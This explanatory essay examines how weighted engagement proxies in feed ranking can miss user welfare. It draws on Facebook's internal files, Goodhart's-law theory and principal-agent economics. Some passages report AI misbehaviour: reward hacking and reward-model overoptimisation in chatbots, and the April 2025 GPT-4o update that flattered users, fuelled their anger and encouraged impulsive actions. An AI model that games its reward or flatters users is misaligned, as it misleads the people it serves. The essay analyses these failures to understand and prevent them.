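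The files are good evidence of what staff believed, what they proposed and what managers decided. Where they report experiments on randomly chosen users, they are also fairly good evidence of how a weight changed what those users saw. They are much weaker evidence of how far the weights changed what people wrote. A political party publishes the same posts for everyone, so if it becomes more negative, both groups in an A/B test see the more negative posts, and comparing the groups misses the change. Outsiders cannot measure this effect from public data either, because Facebook did not publish how many people saw each post.

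The public record is also incomplete. Cameron and colleagues released documents that a committee of outside experts had reviewed and redacted. They left out two parts of the series that explains the MSI metric because those parts contained sensitive information.

### From five to zero

Staff spent about three years reducing the weight on the angry reaction. Merrill and Oremus give the steps, in likes.

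| Date | Weight of an angry reaction | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | the same |
| 2018 | 4 | the same |
| 2020 | 1.5 | the same |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" raised to 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the Washington Post of misleading readers, because Facebook had given all five reactions the same weight (as the same table shows) and had not singled out anger. Reason (2021) added that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. On those figures, "love" contributed about 26 times as much as "angry" to the total whenever the two had equal weights.

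Both points are correct, and they are evidence against the idea that Facebook set out to promote anger. But they do not show that the weight was harmless, because Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

An invented example shows how a rare reaction can decide the order of posts. For one user, an outrage story has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an angry reaction, and a friend's photo has a 9% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a "love". When "angry" and "love" are each worth 5 points, the story leads by 0.17 to 0.14. The first cut, to 4 points, leaves the story ahead by 0.14 to 0.13. At 1.5 points the photo leads by 0.105 to 0.065, and with the final weights it leads by 0.11 to 0.02.

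The later cuts came slowly. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with unusually many angry reactions, though the files don't show where it used this or how well it worked. By July a proposal was circulating to give several reactions the same weight as a like, or no weight. Another version, late that year, would have kept the weight of "love" and "sad" at 4 because they were safer. It required managers to accept the principle that different emotions could have different weights, and at the last minute they declined to apply it worldwide. A staff member wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution" had won.

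The caution had a reasonable basis. One employee called anger a core human emotion, and another thought posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But equal weights were also a judgement about emotions, because Facebook was treating an angry reaction as just as good a reason to show a post as an affectionate one.

Research in 2020 found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers, which gave staff a simpler reason to act. Facebook first cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5. According to Metz, a July 2020 proposal records that staff then chose between 0 and 0.5 for "angry" after asking the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. She describes the change to zero as a revision of the MSI metric, while Merrill and Oremus describe it as a change to the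 signals of users' wishes that the algorithm used. Facebook may have changed both together.

After the weight reached zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were as active as before, according to one of the documents. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off after all.

That conclusion is probably right for the last cut, from 1.5 to zero, but it is less certain for the whole reduction from five. Before the last cut, an angry reaction counted for only 1.5 likes, and there were 63 billion likes a week against 429 million angry reactions. Angry reactions therefore added about 1% as many points as likes did (1.5 × 0.429 / 63), so removing them was unlikely to change overall activity much. Facebook was also making other fixes at about the same time. For instance, it stopped counting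 single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes and which people used to push posts up the feed.

Facebook usually demoted a bad post by halving its score. This sometimes failed because scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. Half a billion is still far above a few hundred, so such a post could stay at the top of a feed after Facebook had demoted it.

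### The downstream term

The dispute about reshares reached more senior people at the company. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Later, staff focused on a part of the ranker called "downstream MSI". When Facebook decided whether to show a post to a user, say Ana, most terms in the score predicted what Ana would do. The downstream term predicted how much other people would comment on the post or reshare it if it spread from her through a chain of reshares. A post that Ana would barely notice could rank high in her feed because strangers were likely to argue about it later.

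In early tests, weakening the downstream share term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. The change depended on a classifier, a model that labels posts by topic. According to the *Big Levers* plan, the civic classifier missed many posts in countries that the company considered at risk of violence, so staff wanted to test removing the term from all posts there. They also wanted to test slowing down fast-moving reshares and demoting reshares two or more steps from the original post. The experiment was to run for a month in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States, with 3% in the three test groups and 1% in a control group.

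Staff also considered such measures easier to defend, because they changed how posts spread and did not require Facebook to judge each post. The document includes the plan for this experiment but not its results.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on a proposal to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health posts. In notes to colleagues afterwards, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

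This condition was hard to meet because the downstream term was meant to produce more comments and reshares, and MSI gave up to 30 points for each one. If the term worked as intended, removing it would probably lower MSI, even if every lost comment was an insult. The dispute was about whether the interactions Zuckerberg stood to lose were worth keeping, and MSI did not measure that.

Facebook (2021) told the US Senate in written answers that no single metric decided whether a team had done well, and that a team that increased both engagement and problematic content would not count as successful. That may have been true of performance reviews, but according to Stepanov, a team could not widely launch a change that reduced problematic content if the change also materially reduced MSI.

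Facebook partly changed its position in August 2021, when it announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, told the Wall Street Journal that for sensitive topics such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses nearly a decade of data on users' reactions to news to trace what followed for news publishers. Facebook later showed civic content less often and stopped recommending civic and political groups. These measures reduce the reach of careful political reporting as well as that of the attack posts.

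## Why maximising a weighted sum of proxies can miss the goal

Facebook's staff argued for years about how many points a comment should earn, but a platform can miss its goal even when its predictions are accurate and it has no history of bad decisions. We can use a small model with invented numbers to work out when that happens and how it changes as the ranking becomes more selective.

### A feed with value and bait

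Suppose every post has two hidden qualities. Its value, V, is how much the user would appreciate it on reflection. Its bait, B, is how strongly it provokes people to respond, whether or not they value it. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. V and B are independent, so posts with a lot of bait are no less valuable on average than the rest.

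The platform cannot observe V or B. It has two signals:

likes = V + noise

comments = 0.4V + B

The noise is a third independent standard normal number. An average post gets 0 on both signals, and a negative number just means fewer likes or comments than average. The long-run goal here is the user's welfare, which bait reduces:

welfare = V − 0.5B

If likes have weight a and comments have weight c, collecting the terms gives

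score = (a + 0.4c) × V + c × B + a × noise

Ranking by this score helps the user only if the score and welfare tend to rise together, which their covariance measures. V and B are independent and each has a variance of 1, so the covariance is the coefficient of V in the score times 1, plus the coefficient of B times −0.5:

covariance = (a + 0.4c) − 0.5c = a − 0.1c

Increasing the weight on likes raises the covariance between a post's score and its value to the user, while increasing the weight on comments by the same amount lowers it by a tenth as much. When the weight on comments is more than ten times the weight on likes, the covariance is negative, so posts with higher scores are on average worse for the user.

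The expected welfare of the highest-scoring of n posts is the covariance of welfare and score, divided by the standard deviation of the score and multiplied by the average maximum of n standard normal draws. The standard deviation is √[(a + 0.4c)² + c² + a²]. The average maximum is about 1.54 for 10 posts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Weights (like, comment) | Value, best of 100 | Bait, best of 100 | Welfare, best of 10 | Welfare, best of 100 | Welfare, best of 1,000 |
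|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 1, 5 | 1.27 | 2.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 1, 30 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

A post chosen at random has an expected welfare of 0, and a platform that could see welfare directly would get 2.80 from the best of 100. With weights of 1 and 5 the ranking still beats a random choice, but it has lost 88% of what likes alone achieved. With weights of 1 and 30 it does worse than random, and searching through more posts makes it worse still. (Facebook's points for a like and a significant comment had the same ratio, but the model measures signals in standard deviations from the average, so it says nothing about the size of Facebook's effect.)

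A platform that looked only at the value column might not notice the problem, because even with weights of 1 and 30, the top post is one standard deviation more valuable than average. Comments have a correlation of 0.37 with value but −0.08 with welfare, so an analyst who checked them against value alone would call them a useful signal.

The best comment weight in this model is negative. With likes weighted at 1 and comments at −0.5, the top post's welfare is 1.92, because comments contain information about bait that the platform can use to subtract bait from the score. But finding that weight requires knowing how comments relate to welfare.

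With any fixed pair of weights, more selection always moves welfare in the same direction, so the model cannot produce a ranking that helps at first and does harm later. That pattern requires one of several other mechanisms.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms that people often lump together under Goodhart's law.

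Regressional Goodhart occurs because picking the highest-scoring posts partly selects for luck. If the model feed ranks by likes alone, the top post of 100 has an average score of 3.55 and an average value of 1.77, so about half of its score is noise. No inexact measure can avoid this, but the ranking still picks better posts than chance would. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of rational agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. In practice, that means pulling each estimate towards the average, and pulling less reliable estimates further. This doesn't change the ranking if every post's signal is equally noisy, because all the scores shrink together. It helps when some posts, such as new ones, have much less data than others.

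Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. Suppose engineers study clips of one to ten minutes, find that people who watch for longer are more satisfied, and give every minute the same weight. The ranker then favours eight-hour videos that keep playing after the viewer has fallen asleep. The engineers' data were accurate, but the relationship between watching and satisfaction held only in the range they had studied. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, a simple formula approximates a more complicated relationship well until selection reaches extreme values. In the other, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as it does when the viewer falls asleep. Either can make a ranking improve and then deteriorate.

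A correlation can also break when someone acts on it, which is called causal Goodhart. Interesting posts attract long comment threads, so thread length is some evidence that a post is interesting. If the platform then puts a "What do you think?" box under every post, threads get longer but the posts are no more interesting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbots, which companies train partly with reward models that predict how people would rate an answer. If informative answers happen to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training the chatbot with it then produces longer answers that are no better.

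Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. A cook who learns that comments raise a post's rank might put an obvious mistake in a recipe so that viewers will correct it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. They also describe a subtler version, in which someone doesn't care about the metric but takes advantage of the selection based on it. A propagandist with twenty possible messages can publish the one most likely to start an argument and let the platform spread it.

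One feed can have all of these problems at once, but they need different fixes. Better data reduces the noise but doesn't solve the problem in the cook example.

### When a few errors are enormous

The errors in the model feed follow a bell curve, so very large ones are extremely rare. Many other quantities, such as wealth and the audiences of online videos, are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

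Suppose that, in the feed that uses only likes, one post in 1,000 has an error in its score large enough to put it above every normal post. Suppose also that these errors vary so much in size that, when there are several such posts, the one with the largest error ranks first, regardless of how valuable the post is.

| Posts to choose from | Chance that no post has a gross error | Expected welfare of the top post | The same without gross errors |
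|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00 | 2.72 |

The ranking improves as the pool grows from 10 posts to 100, then gets worse. With 10,000 posts it is no better than choosing at random, but an engineer who tested it only on small pools would see almost nothing wrong.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In their setup, the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, and only items whose proxy exceeds a threshold are kept. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the expected value of the goal among the kept items approaches its average over all items as the threshold rises.

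The outcome can be worse than that if the errors depend on the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example in which stronger selection makes the goal infinitely bad, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. There, the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors, so the most extreme scores come mostly from them. This could plausibly happen in a feed if comment predictions were much more erratic for inflammatory posts than for holiday photos.

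El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have been shown. The designers' measure underestimates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the true goal was 56,539, but the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on that goal. The satisfaction formula makes such a large gap easier to get. A nearly perfect match between item and taste earns up to 100,000 points in a single round, so small differences between algorithms can produce very large differences in score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice.

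*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens as selection on the proxy becomes ever stronger.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It approaches its maximum, and the proxy still tells the top items apart |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, but the proxy no longer tells the top items apart |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
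| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "weak" for cases where further optimisation is useless and "strong" for cases where it is harmful, so a result stated in one vocabulary may need translating into the other.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the expected goal among items whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m is roughly m times the covariance of goal and proxy, divided by the variance of the proxy. They prove this for errors that vary less than the goal. Rescaling a score doesn't change the ranking, so this condition amounts to a positive covariance between score and goal. The model feed therefore shows the benign form of Goodhart's law when comments weigh less than ten times as much as likes, and the strong form when they weigh more.

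A rule of thumb in this literature is that heavier-tailed errors are more dangerous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier results as showing that optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. Majka and El-Mhamdi found an exception in an example where large errors tend to occur on bad items. The goal still falls to its minimum, but faster when the error's tail is lighter. The dependence between goal and error can matter as much as the tails, and platforms know little about either.

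It is unclear whether real feeds have heavy-tailed errors. A predicted probability can't exceed 1, which limits the damage any one like or reply term can do. Predicted watch time has no such limit, and neither did Facebook's scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for chatbots and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but feeds are quite different systems.

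### What the score leaves out

Even if every signal in a score perfectly measures part of the goal, the score can still omit other parts. Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers of AI systems face the same problem and should plan for objectives that are never complete.

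Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved this formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually getting more of one attribute requires giving up some of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

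One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is their sum. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers put revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality in the proxy. They leave out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

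The next table adds an invented starting point, a minimum of zero for each attribute, and the assumption that the machine uses up spare resources before it cuts anything.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
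| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises to 20, the highest possible level, and then falls below where it started. The proxy therefore can't be used to determine when the machine should stop.

Maximising the proxy reduces the omitted attributes to zero. If the machine stopped with some diversity left, it could still raise the proxy by reducing diversity a little and using the freed attention to increase revenue, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that this holds for every omitted attribute, if the process converges.

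An attribute can reach its minimum without disaster, and in the example utility falls only to 14.1. Their main theorem gives conditions under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns help cause this collapse, because each extra unit of revenue adds less utility than the one before, while each lost unit of well-being removes at least as much.

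The theorem concerns fixed objectives and unlimited optimisation, so it only partly fits a feed. A ranker can't make the community's well-being arbitrarily low by sorting posts, and users can leave. The attributes also may not compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws on the economists' distinction between substitutes, where effort on one task makes another harder, and complements, where it makes the other easier. An accurate, well-told news report may please both advertisers and readers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies once a platform has used up such opportunities and has to make trade-offs.

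They also prove that some remedies work. If the machine has to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. In the example, this would stop the process at 19.5. But somebody has to know how to hold well-being constant, which is difficult because well-being is so hard to measure.

Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly, which works if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly relative to the updates. It guarantees nothing if the machine can destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. At each update, the designers put the attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 1/4, against 1/12 for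 each of the others, so the designers were right to put those two in the proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10, and the optimisation should stop.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the machine leaves the others unchanged. The proofs assume smooth diminishing returns and, more importantly, that the person can see the state of the world well enough to judge which attributes now matter most. Platforms often retune their weights, but retuning to raise engagement isn't this remedy, which requires the person to respond to the attributes the proxy omits.

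### Paying for what can be measured

Economists had studied much the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and clear writing to drill the basic skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had even given her students answers to the state's tests to improve her performance rating.

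In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy measurements and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on them. Suppose effort is equally burdensome on every task. The worker will then put all of it into the task with the highest bonus. If the employer also wants some effort on a task that nobody can measure, and so nobody can reward, the bonus on the measurable task may have to be zero. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when some of the work is easy to measure. More generally, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure.

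A creator's pay in a feed is partly reach, and the weights are the bonus rates. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, a platform that can't measure accuracy should be cautious about rewarding comments, even if it can count comments perfectly. However, it can't weaken the incentives by dividing all the weights by ten, because the order of posts stays the same. It would have to rank partly by something other than the measured signals, such as the date, or limit what any creator can gain. (Ranking by date also rewards something, namely posting often.)

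Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that constraints can replace incentives. An employer who can't measure a salesperson's work accurately may do better to forbid selling for competitors than to offer a larger bonus. X's reduction for repeated authors similarly limits the gain from flooding the feed without requiring X to judge the posts.

Another reason to weaken a bonus, besides noise, is that the measure it rewards can lead workers to put effort in the wrong places. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite the economist George Baker's work on such measures as an explanation for weak incentives. In a simple version using the model feed, a creator can add value v and bait b to a post at a cost of ½(v² + b²), and receives reach in proportion to the score. The creator's best choice is to make v proportional to a + 0.4c and b proportional to c. The effect on welfare, v − 0.5b, is then proportional to a − 0.1c.

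This is the same expression as the covariance. If comments have more than ten times the weight of likes, the platform selects worse posts from those that exist and also rewards creators for making worse ones. The two expressions match exactly only because value and bait vary equally and take the same effort to produce, but the effects on selection and creation will often be in the same direction even when these conditions don't hold. Real creators also compete for a limited number of places.

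*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies results from Holmstrom and Milgrom, and from Baker, to AI systems trained on a finite set of measurements. It argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in these systems. Engineers can write out a ranking formula in full, whereas an employer can only guess how a worker perceives a bonus scheme.

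### Whether more signals help

Platforms often respond to the faults of one signal by adding others. Whether this helps depends on what the new signals have in common with the old ones.

The table gives the expected welfare of the best of 100 posts in two cases. In the first, the platform averages several signals that each measure value with one unit of independent noise. In the second, each signal also measures bait, so that signal = V + B + independent noise.

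| Number of signals | Only independent errors | Every signal also reads bait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 0.89 |

When the signals' errors are independent, they average out, and four signals remove most of the loss. An error that all the signals share remains however many are added. Even an unlimited number of signals that all respond to bait is worth only half as much as a single signal that doesn't. Comments, reshares and long visits may well all respond to bait, because a provocative post can raise all three.

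In tests on chatbots, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of their errors, because all the models made some of the same mistakes. Models that differed from an early stage of training worked better together than models that differed only in the final stage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such combinations help.

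Flagging posts that score high on some signals but not others can miss errors that all the signals share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows this limit for groups of automated judges, whose disagreements reveal errors peculiar to individual judges but not errors they all make. On a feed, the post with the most bait could score high on every engagement signal.

Adding a signal also reduces the influence of those already in the sum, even if their weights stay the same. When the model feed ranks by likes alone, the score's correlation with likes is 1. Adding comments at weight 5, with likes still at weight 1, reduces it to 0.48. If likes had been keeping bait out of the feed, they now do so much less effectively. The team that added comments may have checked that comments are a reasonable signal without checking how adding them would change the influence of likes.

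### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company thinks something like this happened to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Part of a chatbot's training relies on a weighted combination similar to the one a recommender uses to rank posts. The model writes answers, OpenAI rates them on several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI writes that the signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

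The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong with the answer, but users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

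The checks before release mostly missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. The test had the same flaw as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked at the time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user data, and later called that the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

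In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The gap between a thumbs-up today and a user's welfare months later is the same kind as in the model feed.

OpenAI's account is valuable because companies rarely explain such failures in this much detail, but it is better evidence of what happened than of why. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or the result of retraining the model without the new reward, which would have been the obvious way to test the explanation. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Dilution of the primary signal is plausible and fits the arithmetic, but nobody outside the company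 can confirm how much of the change it caused.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results looked good. This gives the people who thought the model felt off more power to stop a release.

### How hard a platform can safely push

Optimising a proxy strongly doesn't always fail. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's errors are independent of the goal and have sufficiently light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, then selecting more strictly on the proxy raises the expected goal without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless if the goal has a heavier tail. If a few posts are far more valuable than the rest and the errors are modest by comparison, a post with an extreme score is probably one of those few.

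Between these cases and the bad ones, whether a proxy helps depends on how selective the system is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors and a goal with an upper limit. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is 14% of the items. A feed that shows 35 posts out of 2,000 selects fewer than 2%, so it would need a correlation of about 0.9998. An engagement score is very unlikely to be that closely related to welfare. But if the errors are normally distributed, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the system selects about one item in 50 billion. Whether a given correlation is high enough therefore depends on rare errors that a typical sample won't contain.

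In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a far more capable system, an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy for the outcomes its designer wants. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's preferences, whereas random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. A program that sorts existing posts has far less freedom than such an agent, so the catastrophe doesn't carry over to feeds. But moderate optimisation can also help in feeds. In the feed with gross errors, choosing from 100 posts worked better than choosing from 10 or 1,000.

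A platform's score keeps rising after welfare has started to fall, so the platform can't use it to decide when to stop optimising. For that it needs a separate measurement of welfare, even if it is slow and expensive.

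## Prediction noise and creators who adapt to the weights

Even if a platform has such a measurement and knows how well each signal separates the items people value from the rest, the signal that does this best should not necessarily get the most weight. A ranker works with predictions of what users will do, and some predictions are much noisier than others. Creators also change what they publish when they learn what the ranking rewards. Milli and colleagues study both problems in one small model.

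### Two creators and one user

The model has two creators with one item each, and a user who values one of the items more than the other. For each signal, the platform's prediction is the sum of four parts:

prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

An item's value to the user is fixed. Bias is the gap between that value and the user's tendency to take a particular action. For example, an article with a pretty photo may get more clicks than its value warrants. Noise is random error that averages to zero and arises because the model learned from limited data. Effort is whatever the creator does to get more of an action without improving the item, such as writing a clickbait title.

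| Property of a signal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Value-faithfulness | The expected prediction for the better item minus the expected prediction for the other, before any effort |
| Variance | The variance of the noise in the prediction |
| Strategy-robustness | How expensive it is for a creator to push the prediction up |

Effort on a signal reduces the creator's utility by ½ × A × effort², where A is the signal's strategy-robustness. A little manipulation therefore reduces utility only slightly, but each additional unit reduces it by more than the last.

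The platform computes the usual weighted sum and puts the item with the higher score first. The user's utility is the probability that the first item is the better one. A creator's utility is the probability that their item comes first, minus the cost of their effort.

### Faithfulness divided by variance

Leave effort aside for now, and write F for a signal's value-faithfulness and S for its variance. The better item leads by Σ wⱼFⱼ on average, and the noise in that lead has a variance of 2Σ wⱼ²Sⱼ, because both items' predictions are noisy. The chance that the better item comes first is then

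Φ( Σ wⱼFⱼ / √(2Σ wⱼ²Sⱼ) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x.

A little more weight on signal j increases the average lead in proportion to Fⱼ and the variance in proportion to wⱼSⱼ. At the best weights, the ratio of these two effects must be the same for every signal. Otherwise the platform could do better by moving weight to the signal with the higher ratio. So Fⱼ / (wⱼSⱼ) is constant, which means that

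wⱼ is proportional to Fⱼ / Sⱼ

For example, a video app might predict clicks and recommendations to friends. Recommendations have a faithfulness of 0.8, but people rarely make them, so their variance is 4. Clicks have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.5. The formula gives recommendations a weight of 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 and clicks a weight of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the less faithful signal gets four times the weight.

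| Weights (recommendation, click) | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 61.1% |
| 0.67, 0.33 (proportional to faithfulness) | 63.6% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 65.5% |
| 0.2, 0.8 (the formula) | 68.8% |
| 0, 1 | 65.5% |

This gives some support to Netflix's reliance on plentiful viewing data over scarcer ratings. It also means the right weights change as data accumulate. Variance usually falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data. With four times as much data on recommendations, clicks and recommendations should therefore get equal weights, and with eight times as much, recommendations should get twice the weight of clicks. By this reasoning, a new button should start with a low weight, but Facebook tended to give new features high weights because it wanted people to adopt them.

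The simple formula assumes that errors in different signals are independent. If they are correlated, the best weights can change a great deal. In the example, a correlation of 0.71 between the two predictions' errors would reduce the best weight on recommendations to zero, and a higher correlation would make it negative.

In simulations with many items, Milli and colleagues also found that the formula was close to the best weights when all the valued items had the same average predictions, but noticeably off when they did not. In one simulation where they differed, the formula gives clicks 87% of the weight. It ignores that some valued items attract far fewer clicks than others. By a rough calculation, treating that spread as extra noise would reduce the share to about 73%.

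A platform can estimate the variance by retraining its model on random resamples of its data and measuring how much the predictions change. Even without exact numbers, the theory can reduce the number of weights worth testing, because a signal that is both less faithful and noisier than another should have less weight.

### Effort that cancels out

Now let the creators respond. Each increases effort on a signal until the next bit costs as much as it gains:

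effortⱼ = f × wⱼ / Aⱼ

Here f is how much one extra point of score increases an item's chance of coming first. It is the same for both creators, because whatever probability one gains, the other loses. They therefore put equal effort into clickbait titles. The effects cancel out, so the better item comes first exactly as often as it would if both titles were honest.

The best weights for the user are therefore the same as before, however easy a signal is to manipulate. Both creators would be better off if neither had made the effort, so the best weights for them discourage effort by favouring signals that are hard to manipulate.

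Suppose recommendations are four times as hard to manipulate as clicks (A = 4 for recommendations and A = 1 for clicks). With the user's best weights, each creator spends effort worth 4.2% of the value of first place, nearly all of it on clicks. The best weights for the creators place about 99% of the total weight on recommendations. That reduces the wasted effort to 0.2%, but it also lowers the chance that the better item comes first from 68.8% to 61.2%.

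Creators can benefit from noise, because they have little reason to make an effort when the ranking is mostly luck. Milli and colleagues conclude that creators also do well when there is very little noise, because a small increase in effort then rarely changes the ranking.

This second conclusion doesn't hold in general. The proof shows that the stronger creator can't gain from a small change in effort, but it doesn't rule out the weaker one gaining from a large change. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and almost no noise, the weaker creator could close the gap and win with effort equal to about 18% of the value of first place. The noise in the worked example is large enough to prevent this. But when predictions are accurate and manipulation takes little effort, the creators' efforts don't necessarily cancel out, so strategy-robustness may still matter to the user.

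### When effort changes what users get

The result that manipulation leaves users unharmed depends on the assumption that effort never changes an item's value. Milli and colleagues note that it would fail if effort improved the items. It would also fail if effort made them worse, for example by giving them misleading titles.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators choose how much quality and how much gaming to put into an item. Both increase engagement, but gaming is cheaper and users dislike it. The platform shows the most engaging item that the user would still prefer to leaving. In a simple case:

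engagement = quality + gaming

user's utility = 1 + quality − gaming

creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

A user who leaves gets a utility of 0, γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality, and an appearance in the feed is worth 1 to a creator. The table gives the averages at equilibrium with two creators.

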